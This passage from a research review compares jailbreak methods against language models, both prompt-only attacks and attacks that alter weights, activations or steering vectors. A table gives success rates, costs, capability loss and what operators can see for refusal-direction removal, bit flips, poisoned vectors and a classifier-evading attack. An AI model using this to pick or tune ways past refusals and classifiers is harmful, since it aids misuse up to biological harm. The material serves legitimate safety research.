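The two studies, both from Anthropic, are more consistent than they appear from their headline figures. An average over 28 jailbreaks includes many simple ones that barely reduce the model's performance but no longer get past the company's classifiers. In Zhu's tests, longer and more elaborate jailbreaks reduced performance more. Some complex ciphers got past the classifiers 52% to 92% of the time, but the model lost about a third of its accuracy. For most of these attacks, evading the classifiers still meant some loss of performance.

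The attack by Davies and colleagues was the exception. It got past the classifiers in 92% to 100% of tests on 25 harmful biology prompts, and Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% of its accuracy. Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not count on jailbreaks making a model less capable. The advice is sound because one effective jailbreak that barely reduces capability is enough to disprove the assumption. But their tests covered only one company's models and used harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

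Jailbreaks may reduce performance more on longer tasks. Performance fell more on questions that needed more reasoning, with an average loss of 21.8% on GPQA Diamond compared with 12.0% on a test that relied mostly on recall. In a preliminary experiment where the model acted as an agent, several jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average, probably because small mistakes accumulate over many steps.

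Inside attacks have usually reduced a model's general performance less than prompt-only jailbreaks have. Removing the refusal direction lowered scores by under one percentage point on most standard tests, and the bit flips lowered them by about two or three. Zhu's team also cites a 2025 study by Nikolić and colleagues, in which fine-tuning away refusals had almost no effect on performance, while PAIR, a prompt-only attack, reduced it by over 90% on some tasks. Steering is less predictable, because a strong enough vector makes the model incoherent.

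On the strongest models, inside attacks now seem to produce only slightly better answers to short questions than prompt-only jailbreaks do. The difference could still be large for agents, since a model without refusals doesn't have to decode a prompt written in cipher at every step. To test this, researchers would need to give the same long tasks to a model jailbroken from inside and to one jailbroken through its prompt.

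### The cases side by side

The table below lists the main cases. The two steering attacks are the averaged random vectors of Korznikov and colleagues and the poisoned vectors of Aidakhmetov and colleagues. The last row gives the success rate and loss that Zhu's team measured for the attack by Davies and colleagues. Only the success rates in the three rows marked A can be ranked, because those attacks were tested on the same models and requests with the same judge, while the models, judges and years in the other rows differ too much.

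| Attack | Access needed | Effort | Success | Loss of ability | What the operator can see | Year and group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the refusal direction | Write access at every layer, or the weights | Under $5 of computing for a 70-billion-weight model | 22.6% on Llama-2 7B, 79.2% on Qwen 7B | Under 1 point on average, more on TruthfulQA | Nothing if the attacker runs the model | 2024, A |
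| Suffix search for each request | Gradients to find the suffix, then prompts | A new search every time | 34.5% on Llama-2 7B, 79.5% on Qwen 7B | Near zero on Claude models in later tests | Nonsense text in the prompt | 2024, A |
| PAIR | Prompts and replies | Repeated rewriting by a second model | 7.5% on Llama-2 7B, 58.0% on Qwen 7B | Over 90% on some tasks in a later study | Repeated attempts | 2024, A |
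| Bit flips | A shared graphics card and knowledge of the weights | At most 25 flips, plus a search for usable faults | 69% to 91% on five models | 3.3 points | Changed weights, and memory errors if error correction is on | 2025, not comparable |
| Averaged random vectors | Write access at one layer, and replies | Many attempts on a first request | 50.4% on Llama 3.1 70B, 63.4% on Falcon3 7B | Under 1% on MMLU in a separate test at moderate strength | The vectors and a run of harmful requests | 2025, not comparable |
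| Poisoned steering vector | A copy of the model, and a victim who installs the vector | Altering example texts and finding a victim | 20% to 55% on two small models | Advertised behaviour mostly unchanged | Plain harmful requests | 2026, not comparable |
| JULI | Top five token probabilities | A small network, and one call for each token | Score of 4.19 out of 5 on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Lower score of 3.19 when judged for useful content | Hundreds of short calls for a long answer | 2025, not comparable |
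| Automated attack on classifiers | Prompts only | 660,000 queries and $330 | 92% to 100% of exchanges pass the classifier | About 2% on Claude Opus 4.6 | A very large number of flagged requests | 2026, not comparable |

Even the ranking within group A does not hold for every model, since PAIR beat removal of the refusal direction on the two larger Llama-2 models. The success figures in the last two rows measure different things from the rest. One is an average score, and the other counts exchanges that a classifier failed to stop.

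### Which kind of access matters more

Inside access is a concern because each attempt accomplishes more. One edit or vector can weaken refusals across many requests, and the model usually keeps its abilities. *Can Open Be Too Open?*, a review by Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues (2026), also finds that attacks using the weights can outperform the best black-box ones. Some of them transfer to other models, occasionally even unrelated ones. An attacker can therefore use inside access to an open model to design a prompt-only attack on a closed one.

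Prompt-only jailbreaks are arguably the greater worry because almost anyone can send prompts, even to the most capable models. In October 2026, Zingg and colleagues listed OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini 3 families as fully closed. In the table, only the success figures for JULI and the attack on classifiers come from such models. The experiments that changed activations or weights all used open models, such as Llama, Qwen and Gemma. Anyone with enough hardware can download those, so partial access adds little to the danger they pose.

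A prompt attack with a low success rate can still produce more harmful answers than an inside attack if many more people use it. Suppose 10,000 people try a prompt attack that works 5% of the time, while ten people have inside access and succeed 80% of the time. The prompt attackers get 500 harmful answers, compared with eight for the inside attackers. For common harms such as fraud, the 500 probably matter more. The total matters much less for a harm that needs only one capable and persistent person, such as a biological attack. The risk then depends on whether that person can get a complete and accurate answer from a strong model, by whichever route is open to them.

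An attacker may also combine the two methods. On a Qwen model with 14 billion weights, Li and colleagues found that harmful requests succeeded 4% of the time without steering and 42% with a benign steering vector for self-awareness. Adding simple prompt attacks raised the rate to 80%. If a company offered steering on one of the strongest closed models, its customers could attack that model as prompt attackers already can, but with some of an inside attacker's power. Only the company's limits on vectors and its classifiers would restrain them.
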